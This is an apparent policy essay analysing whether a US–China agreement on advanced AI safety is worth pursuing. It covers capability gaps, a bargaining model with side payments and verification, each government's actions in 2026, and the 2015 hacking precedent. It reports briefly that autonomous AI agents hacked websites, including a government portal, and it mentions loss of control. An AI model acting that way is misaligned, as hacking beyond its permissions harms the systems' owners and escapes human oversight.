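# A US–China deal on advanced AI safety: whether it is worth pursuing, and what each side could offer the other

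## What a deal would be, and how to reason about one

A US–China agreement on AI safety would commit one or both governments to safety measures, which are steps that make advanced AI less likely to cause serious harm. These could include testing a model before its release, adding safeguards against misuse, or limiting how much computing power a company may use for training. The most important measures concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. Each government also treats AI as a source of military and economic power over the other. Whether an agreement is worth pursuing therefore depends on what each could offer that the other wants, and on whether either could tell if the other was keeping its promises.

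Some of the dangers cross borders whatever the state of the rivalry. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (QOSHE, 2026), an essay by the AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer, gives the example of someone using a model to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid. The harm to the victims is the same whichever country that person lives in. Both governments worry about such non-state actors, meaning criminals, terrorists and others who act for no government. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, would not stay inside one country either.

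Official talks stalled after one meeting in 2024, but the question became pressing in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, date this change to 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. OpenAI later acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If agents like these got into sensitive Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack.

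In one week in November, the two governments moved closer on AI safety but further apart on technology. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the new limits also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and the day after that Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply.

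The official steps between the two governments up to then are few enough to list:

- September 2015: Barack Obama and Xi agree that neither government will hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain.
- November 2023: Joe Biden and Xi, meeting in California, agree to open government talks on AI.
- May 2024: officials hold the first such talks, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
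- May 2026: Trump and Xi, meeting in Beijing, agree to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- September 2026: after a summit in Washington, both governments announce a line of communication for serious AI incidents (the incident channel) and an AI dialogue to meet by November.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI.
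- 20 November 2026: Trump announces the "joint guardrails".

### Who is ahead, and by how much

The United States leads China in AI models, though estimates of the lead vary by source and date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. In its data, which run to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

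In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On a public science test, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on CAISI's own private programming test, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI is not neutral, but its estimate is more believable than DeepSeek's because it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

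The same thing happened in July with Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, and cited its place in a ranking for one kind of coding. Tests by two government institutes, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found its hacking skills well below those of the newest frontier models.

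Bloomberg Intelligence gave the autumn's lowest estimate of the US lead. On 5 October it put the top Chinese models only 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from about 9% in May, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The gap in points doesn't show how far behind they are in time, since the difference between DeepSeek's 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4 could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year. By 27 November, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47 on another index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States cut off Chinese access to rented chips and American companies blocked distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of another,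 usually stronger, model.

Most estimates of the American lead that are given in months fall between four and nine. The low end is Epoch AI's figure for 2026, which compares open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, so its release cannot be undone. Most Chinese models are open-weight. These figures may understate the American lead because they date models by public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from early December, adds about two months for models that American companies keep in-house. It also estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind, rather than six or seven, if they could not learn from American work.

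The gap in computing power is much wider. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put it at just over 5% at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, though the range is very wide. Domestic production will not close the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

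China is not the weaker party in everything. QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States could keep its lead in the most advanced models while Chinese companies spread slightly weaker, cheaper ones around the world and build AI into factories and machines. So each side has an advantage that the other would like to limit.

### Three kinds of deal

In a matching deal, as in arms control, each side takes the same measure on condition that the other does too. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

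In a purchase, one side takes a measure and the other gives a side payment, which is something unrelated to AI safety, such as chips or lower tariffs. MacCarthy and Schonander reject one such deal, in which the United States would let China have more powerful chips and China would restrict its open-weight models.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed the term "parallel action" for an arrangement in which each side does what it judges to be in its own interest and the two exchange information about risks, tests and safeguards. Governments can exchange this information officially (Track 1), or experts can do so unofficially (Track 2). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something close to parallel action before the Shenzhen summit, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

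MacCarthy and Schonander think the official dialogue should stick to parallel action, and red lines or limits on releases should wait until the two sides have built some trust. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters in November that a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. These judgements are about what is feasible in the near term and leave open whether a larger deal would be worth having.

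It can be hard to tell from an announcement which kind of deal the two sides have made. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's adherence to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons depended on the other's, although it looks like a matching deal because both presidents affirmed the same rule. Each country wanted to keep humans in charge anyway, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so. A useful test is whether either side would act differently if the other pulled out. If neither would, the deal is parallel action.

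### A simple model

Suppose a country is considering a single safety measure. Let $c$ be the measure's burden on that country, counting money, delay and any ground lost to competitors. Let $b$ be the benefit to the country itself, and $s$ the benefit to its rival. $s$ is a spillover, the good or harm that one country's AI safety choices bring to the other. The units are arbitrary but must be the same throughout.

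If $b$ exceeds $c$, the country gains by acting and needs no deal. This case is easy to overlook and may be common. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down or held models back for longer, Chinese companies would have less new work to learn from, so the United States would lose less of its lead than people assume. A lower $c$ strengthens the case for regulating without waiting for Beijing. But there is no agreed way to value the lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer.

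If $b$ is less than $c$, the country loses $c - b$ by acting alone. It will want at least that much in compensation. The rival, for its part, will pay no more than the measure is worth to it, which is $s$. So a price $p$ suits both sides when

$$c - b \le p \le s$$

The prices that satisfy this condition form the bargaining range. If $c - b$ is larger than $s$, the range is empty and no deal is possible. A deal therefore requires $b + s$ to be at least $c$, meaning that the measure's combined value to the two countries must at least equal its cost.

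Suppose China could require its companies to test models for help with biological weapons before releasing them. The rule would cost China 10 and be worth 4 to China and 9 to the United States. China would lose 6 by adopting it alone, so it would not do so without a deal. The United States would pay up to 9, so any price between 6 and 9 would leave both countries better off. At a price of 7, China gains $7 - 10 + 4 = 1$ and the United States gains $9 - 7 = 2$. The total gain is 3 at any price in that range, and bargaining over the price only decides how the countries split it.

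### What goes wrong when one side pays

The model so far assumes that both sides know all the numbers. In practice, only China knows what the measure is worth to China, and it has a reason to understate $b$. If $b$ is 4 but China convinces the US that it is 1, the lowest price China seems willing to accept rises from 6 to 9, and China collects the whole gain. If China claims that $b$ is zero, no price seems acceptable to both sides, and the deal fails even though both would have gained from it.

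The buyer does worse if $b$ is really 12, because China would then have taken the measure anyway and the United States pays for something it was about to get free. Even a moderate suspicion of this can prevent a deal. Let $q$ be the probability Washington assigns to China acting without payment. The payment changes what China does only with probability $1 - q$, so it is worth at most $(1 - q) \cdot s$ to the United States. With $s$ at 9 and $q$ at one third, the most the United States should pay is 6, which is the least that a China with a $b$ of 4 would accept. If $q$ is any higher, there is no deal. An offer of payment can also delay safety measures, because a government that expects to sell a measure has a reason not to adopt it yet.

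The best evidence about $b$ is what a government does when nobody offers it anything in return. A costly signal is an act that shows a government cares about something, because it would not otherwise make the sacrifice. Holding back a profitable model means giving up a lot of revenue, so it is better evidence than a speech about AI risk, which requires almost no sacrifice.

A payment can also cost the giver more than it is worth to the receiver. This would not happen if the United States paid in cash, but the payments people discuss are things like chips. Let $k$ be the giver's cost per unit of value to the receiver. China will accept no less than 6, which costs the United States $6k$. The United States will bear a cost of at most 9, so a deal is possible only if $6k \le 9$, or $k \le 1.5$.

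Between rivals $k$ can easily be high, since extra computing power helps China build the models that worry Washington. Bessent said in November that the technological lead of American companies was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and on that view every chip sold undermines what the deal was meant to protect. But sales earn money for American companies, and Trump argued on 20 November that China will make its own chips if it cannot buy them. Bessent also reported a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that it may buy under licence. If that reflects a settled preference for Chinese chips, the H200 has lost much of its value as a concession, regardless of how much selling it would hurt America. A tariff cut would probably have a lower $k$, because cheaper imports also help the country that makes the cut.

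A government that takes a measure only because someone pays for it will also be tempted to do the least that passes. Say China agrees to the testing rule at a price of 7, then runs a superficial version that costs it 2, benefits it by 1 and benefits the United States by 2. China comes out with $7 - 2 + 1 = 6$, instead of the 1 it would have had from honest testing. The United States has paid 7 for something worth 2 to it. It can guard against this only through verification, in which each side checks that the other is keeping the agreement. Some measures are much easier to check than others. Outsiders can readily see whether a company has put a model's parameters online, but not whether a laboratory took its own tests seriously.

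The temptation shrinks as $b$ approaches $c$. If the honest version were worth 9 to China and the thin version were unchanged, China would lose 1 on either, before counting what it receives in return, so it would gain nothing by cutting corners. This suggests that the best measures to ask for are those the other side almost wants, because they require little in return and give it little reason to cheat. Unfortunately, these are also the measures it is most likely to adopt without a deal. Avoiding this problem seems to require good evidence about what each government values.

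### The same example with the roles reversed

China may have its own reasons to want a deal, although most American discussion assumes that it is the side that needs persuading. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the strongest models, and those are American. Anthropic shared Mythos with organisations in 15 countries so that they could repair their systems, but none of the organisations were Chinese. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing might reasonably want American companies to keep their agents away from Chinese networks, or to warn Chinese banks and power companies of flaws before selling a model that can exploit them.

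Suppose a measure of this kind has drawbacks worth 10 to the United States, and benefits worth 4 to the United States and 9 to China. By the same arithmetic, Washington will not act alone because it would lose 6 overall, but compensation worth between 6 and 9 would suit both sides. China might offer critical minerals in return. It has suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A long extension would be worth something to American manufacturers.

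The same complications apply here. Washington could demand concessions for safeguards that OpenAI or Anthropic would have adopted anyway. China might lose more than it gains from a lasting promise on minerals, because the threat to cut supplies is one of its few answers to export controls. Chinese officials could not easily find out how carefully an American company had tested its agents. Who bears the cost is a problem in both countries, but it is more visible in the United States. The American government would receive China's concessions while private companies bore much of the cost, so it would have to compel or compensate them.

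Combining the two examples can remove the need for side payments. If each country takes its measure, each pays 10, gets 4 from its own and 9 from the other's, and ends up 3 ahead. In a matching deal like this, each country in effect buys the other's measure with its own. This avoids the trouble with $k$, because neither country hands over chips. Each is still tempted to cheat, since a country that drops its own measure while the other carries on gets 9 instead of 3. Repeated dealings can deter cheating if each side can see what the other is doing.

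Parallel action changes the costs and benefits themselves. Suppose American testers show their Chinese counterparts a cheaper way to run the biological weapons test, and China's cost falls from 10 to 3. The test is worth 4 to China, so China now runs it for its own reasons, and the United States gets its 9 without paying for the test or having to police it. Sharing evidence that a danger is real could have the same effect by raising $b$. This is the strongest argument for beginning with technical exchanges, but it holds only where the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. If China's cost is mostly the business it would lose by restricting open-weight models, better test methods will hardly change it.

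Sharing what testers know also carries a risk, because some of it would help a rival build stronger models. The QOSHE essay would have the countries share how to run a test but not what the test contains. They could discuss how to organise a red team (a group that attacks a model's safeguards to find weaknesses) or how to secure a laboratory where volunteers try out a model's biological advice. They would not share the prompts that break the safeguards or anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

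## How much each government wants safer AI

Judging by what each government has been willing to sacrifice, Washington has cared more about AI safety since June 2026 than Donald Trump's remarks suggest, though its concern is mostly about hacking. Beijing has done less than its documents imply.

### What the United States has done

In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed AI safety. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to International Business Times' *Trump's Call For AI Deregulation Gets Strong Backing From Big Tech*. In July Trump said "foolish rules" must not stop the industry, and his plan threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with burdensome AI laws, according to KIOS's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025). In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*,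 published as the May 2026 summit began, Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, said that safety talks with Beijing had been a non-starter during this period because the United States itself didn't want them.

Gewirtz attributed the change to Claude Mythos, saying the administration could no longer treat the danger as conjecture once Anthropic began briefing officials on what the model could do. The administration acted within weeks. On 5 May the government's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). But on 21 May Trump abruptly called off the signing of an executive order on AI, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead. The administration issued a revised order on 2 June, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump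 Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is almost entirely about hacking and does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of classified tests of cyber ability, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence. It also requires agencies to speed up the defence of government networks, set up a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws, and make security tools available to organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks. All of this is worth doing whatever China does.

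Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a much more expensive step, ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, DW reported. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and in practice it took Anthropic's models off the market until the Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June.

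The United States held back one of its strongest models for 18 days during a race that its president considers decisive. Nothing comparable has come to light in China. But Anthropic, rather than the government, lost revenue, and the controls concerned who could use the models more than how the models behaved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The episode is strong evidence that Washington wants to keep powerful hacking tools out of foreign hands, but weaker evidence that it wants safer models in general.

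The testing framework from the June order is harder to judge, because only the companies taking part can see it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the decision not to publish it, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described what had leaked. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither term has a clear definition. During the review period, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Open-weight models are exempt. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump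 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Companies can ignore the framework on paper, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, describes it in nearly the same words. This description is probably right, since any company that watched Anthropic lose its best product for 18 days has a good reason to volunteer. If so, American developers are giving up more for safety than the word "voluntary" implies.

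But the rule is a poor signal because it is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even confirm that one took place. Beijing therefore cannot tell how strict the reviews are. The Center for American Progress also noted that, because open-weight models are exempt, Chinese models face fewer restrictions inside the United States than American ones do.

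The budget, however, suggests weaker US interest in safer AI. CAISI, which the administration has since renamed, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Some of the serious testing may have moved to the NSA, whose spending on it is not public, so $10 million could understate the effort. Even so, the government would probably give its civilian testers more money if it badly wanted to know how dangerous these models are.

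On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to see that problems get fixed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Whether they meet those dates will be better evidence of how serious the accord is than the signing.

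The binding US rules on frontier AI come from the states. California has a frontier AI law, SB 53, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Beijing can't infer much from either law about what the federal government wants, because the White House spent 2025 trying to discourage such state laws.

### What Trump says

Trump's remarks changed considerably over the autumn. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies and governments to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported Trump's reply that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also called warnings that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. His adviser David Sacks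 instead said that if the companies were frightened by what they saw in their laboratories, they should slow down and stop pretending that they needed permission.

On 24 September 2026, hours before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said China opposed guardrails too and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*). Five days later he said he didn't want to govern AI together with Xi because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

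By November, Trump was telling CBS, "I don't mind guardrails." He said he would work with Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, but would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). In the same interview, he claimed that China "has no guardrails" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

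Trump gave up nothing by making these statements, but his objection to falling behind China is consistent across them. Taken literally, it is an objection to the US acting alone, so much of it would not apply to a measure that China took at the same time. His remark about not governing AI with Xi suggests that he had not drawn this conclusion by the end of September.

Voters may push him further. In CBS News polling from the autumn, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure appropriate uses of AI. This shows distrust, but not how much of the American lead people would give up for safety.

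### What China has done

China has more binding AI rules than the United States, but few of them address extreme dangers, which appear mostly in guidance. Matt Sheehan, who took part in the ChinaTalk conversation with Gewirtz, thinks Beijing is repeating its approach to the internet, which was to control political speech first, then spread the technology through the economy, and only later deal with the side effects. For AI, the first stage ran from 2021 to 2023 and covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. In April 2026 regulators finished rules on human-like AI, which address addiction and the effects on children.

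The main guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards. Sheehan found the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), very general and light on anything Americans would call AI safety. The September 2025 version kept the structure but sorted the risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern over loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The new version also covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gives more weight to job losses.

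The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released the 2025 framework, including its language on loss of control. The regulator's website also carried a commentary by Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute. According to China Daily, Wang wrote that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the framework was meant to protect, among other things, humanity's long-term survival. This is striking language for a regulator's website, but it doesn't commit the regulator to anything. When Sheehan asked people involved in the framework about the safety passages, they said that the issue was on the agenda but that they didn't yet know what they thought about it.

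Standards may turn some of this into practice. On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a working group on AI safety standards, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Sheehan considers one of the more safety-minded organisations in China. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) puts the group's membership at 89 organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. By mid-May the group had met to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The group was formed before Anthropic announced Mythos and before the two presidents agreed to talk about AI, so it is unlikely to have been a bargaining move.

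Zhou's laboratory has also built its own tests for extreme risks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's own findings. So at least one Chinese institution is able and willing to test for extreme risks.

Sheehan said in May that Chinese developers' testing for extreme risks was "nowhere near" the level of the American laboratories, although Moonshot later removed cyberattack material from one model's training data. His explanation is that Chinese companies already spend so much effort complying with government rules that they don't add voluntary tests, while American companies had few rules and put their effort into testing. If he's right, the gap is as much evidence about the companies as about the two governments. Beijing has not made such tests compulsory,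 though doing so could still close the gap.

Beijing will force its AI companies to make large sacrifices when it cares enough about a goal. Its regulators have blocked them from buying Nvidia chips that they want because, according to Gewirtz, officials worry about giving the United States leverage. The government also makes them censor their models. It has not yet forced comparable sacrifices to reduce extreme risks, which is the best evidence that it values protection from those risks less than it values self-sufficiency or political control.

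This could change quickly as Chinese models improve. They have been weaker than American ones, so strict testing would have done less for safety. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, argued that a Chinese laboratory would have a model like Mythos within about nine months, and that criminals could then use it to attack unpatched Chinese systems. Gewirtz expects an eventual crackdown on AI like the one on China's internet companies, which came after years of light regulation.

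Xi has begun to talk as though he expects something similar. In July 2026, he devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to safety. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Center for American Progress reported that some experts thought the speech hinted at future restrictions on open-weight models. But headlines focused on the part about openness, which most people took to mean giving models away. Xi didn't say whether safety or openness should come first if the two conflict.

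### Does Beijing fear terrorists with AI?

Scott Bessent described the talks planned in May as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors, so it matters whether Beijing shares that fear. Sheehan suspects that Beijing worries about this less than Washington does, though he called this a "half-baked take". Americans see their country as a target for terrorists around the world and expect to be the first target of an AI-enabled biological attack. Chinese officials see terrorism as a domestic problem and associate it with one ethnic group. When they feel threatened, it is usually by the United States.

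Gewirtz disagreed. He couldn't think of another regime that plans as obsessively for the worst case as the Communist Party under Xi. If it has worried less about AI and biological weapons, he thought the reason was its assumptions about how much AI adds to what attackers can already do, and those assumptions may be changing. Schneider agreed with Gewirtz, noting that by some accounts fear of terrorists from abroad helped to trigger Beijing's policies in Xinjiang. He added that people in China can't discuss terrorism or organised crime freely in public, so outsiders will see less concern than there is.

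They agree that Beijing has worried less about this than Washington has, but disagree about why. Gewirtz suggested looking at Japan, which has suffered a sarin gas attack. If the Japanese are no more anxious about AI than other people, experience of terrorism probably explains little, and beliefs about what AI can do explain more. No one in the conversation knew whether the Japanese are more anxious.

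This disagreement matters a lot for a deal. If Gewirtz is right, convincing test results would lead Beijing to value its own safeguards more, and sharing those results would require little sacrifice. If Sheehan is right, Beijing would expect the danger shown in the same results to fall on someone else, and Washington would have to offer something in return for Beijing to act.

Later statements fit Gewirtz's view somewhat better. The chair's statement from the July conference called for more cooperation against terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks that abuse AI. In September Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, named misuse by non-state actors as the most promising area for early cooperation. But the people who make such statements know what Washington wants to hear. Beijing may also worry more about criminals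 than terrorists. Sheehan himself said that a specialist on the scam factories of Southeast Asia might see the question very differently.

### What Chinese experts want from a deal

Many Chinese analysts suspect that American safety proposals are a way to hold China back. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, sets out their reasoning. Some observers believe the United States asks for negotiated guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large. Others wonder why a country with no federal AI law should lead the conversation. Some worry that joint tests would let American intelligence agencies look inside Chinese companies, or that a later Congress would abandon the deal and accuse China of breaking it.

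The suspicion is understandable, whatever Washington intends. Export controls and safety talks have come from the same administration, sometimes in the same week, and both would slow Chinese companies down. An offer of talks can't show whether safety or slowing China comes first. A rule that also burdened American companies would be more persuasive, and China's state broadcaster, CCTV, asked for one shortly before the September talks. In a post that the Center for American Progress discusses, CCTV wanted Washington to separate real security threats from technological competition and to prove, with investigations and outside audits, that any rules would bind American companies.

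Chinese experts who write about a deal mostly want a small one. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected several of their views from May. Xiao Qian called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow subjects, such as how to evaluate models and how to communicate after an incident. In a September essay, she criticised Washington for expanding sanctions and export controls while saying it wants to discuss shared risks, and Beijing for never publishing an agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the Americans to set one.

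Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would start from the two countries' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. He wants to bring in other nuclear powers and add detailed procedures for assessing risk. He regards a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems as unrealistic, so he thinks the two sides will need to agree on red lines for its use there.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set three conditions for cooperation:

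- **Reciprocity.** Both sides would exchange incident reports and test methods, and China would not submit to a system of reviews that the United States had designed alone.
- **Bounded scope.** The work would stay with high-risk problems such as cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control, and security would not become an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
- **Openness.** AI governance would not become a club for a few technological powers, and developing countries would have a place in it.

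The demand for reciprocity is easiest to meet where both countries would run the same kind of test anyway. The limit on scope would be harder for Washington to accept, because it protects the open-weight models that worry American officials most. A bilateral deal could meet the demand for openness if other countries could join later, but some Chinese analysts fear that even starting with two countries would damage China's standing as a voice for the developing world.

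None of these experts speaks for the Chinese government, and people who take part in dialogues tend to believe in them. Their conditions still show where a deal would run into domestic resistance in China.

### What each side wants for itself, and what it wants only from the other

Washington wants to examine the hacking abilities of closed American models before their release, patch its own networks, and keep the strongest American models away from foreigners it doesn't trust. It has done all three without any concessions from Beijing, so Beijing has no reason to offer anything for them.

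Washington wants China to control open-weight models more tightly, but it has refused to restrict them at home, partly because American technology companies objected. Geopolitechs gives two reasons why Washington would want Chinese limits anyway. First, if American companies restrict access to their most dangerous models and Chinese companies don't, terrorists and criminals can get the same abilities from China. Second, if only American companies have to wait for reviews, their Chinese competitors catch up. Chinese analysts suspect that the second reason is Washington's motive.

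Beijing wants political control of what models produce, national safety standards, and the ability to run its own tests. It will probably also want serious tests of hacking ability once Chinese models can do what Mythos does. It seems to want American laboratories to show restraint. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party fears an uncontrollable American model more than a Chinese one because the Party believes it controls its own companies. This is a guess about motives, but it fits CCTV's demand for investigations and audits.

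Washington could meet part of that demand while giving up very little. The September accord already commits six American companies to outside audits, and the Illinois law will require audits of frontier developers. Publishing the testing framework, with the classified parts removed, would address another of CCTV's complaints. These steps would help show that American rules apply to American companies.

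Protection against biological weapons falls in between. The American accord and the Chinese framework both cover it, which suggests that each government sees some benefit for itself, but neither government has made its companies test for it. Each would be glad to see the other slow down AI development, but Bessent has said that the United States can't pause because China won't, and Beijing has shown no sign of wanting to hold back its own companies while they are behind.

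## The 2015 agreement against commercial hacking

In September 2015 Xi Jinping promised that China would stop hacking American companies for their trade secrets. Washington wanted this, but Beijing had little wish to do it for its own sake. Security companies were already counting Chinese break-ins, so we can compare the promise with what Chinese hackers did. That makes the agreement the closest precedent for a deal on AI. Hacking fell steeply, but the fall began more than a year before the promise, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

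### A threat in place of a payment

The pressure had built up over two and a half years. FireEye, a company that investigates computer break-ins for its customers, says in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that it published evidence in February 2013 that a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, had been stealing corporate secrets for years. Barack Obama prepared to confront Xi about the theft that June, but Edward Snowden's disclosures about American spying, which came out around the same time, weakened Obama's position.

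In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with stealing secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. The United States had never charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking, and by late summer newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use it. *A New Old Threat*, a 2018 Council on Foreign Relations brief by Segal and Laskai, describes the likely targets as state-owned companies and senior Chinese officials. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

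Both presidents made the same promise, but Obama said at the joint press conference that the United States did not hack for commercial gain anyway. If that was true, the American promise changed nothing, and Washington's real concession was to hold back the sanctions. Spetalnick and Martina (2015), in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*, reported that Obama still threatened to impose sanctions on Chinese hackers who carried on.

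In the simple model, a threat can do the work of a side payment. Suppose that stopping the theft leaves China worse off by 6. Let $h$ be the harm that sanctions would do to China, and let $r$ be the probability, as Beijing sees it, that breaking the promise will bring them. If keeping the promise means no sanctions, China does better to keep it when

$$r \cdot h \ge 6$$

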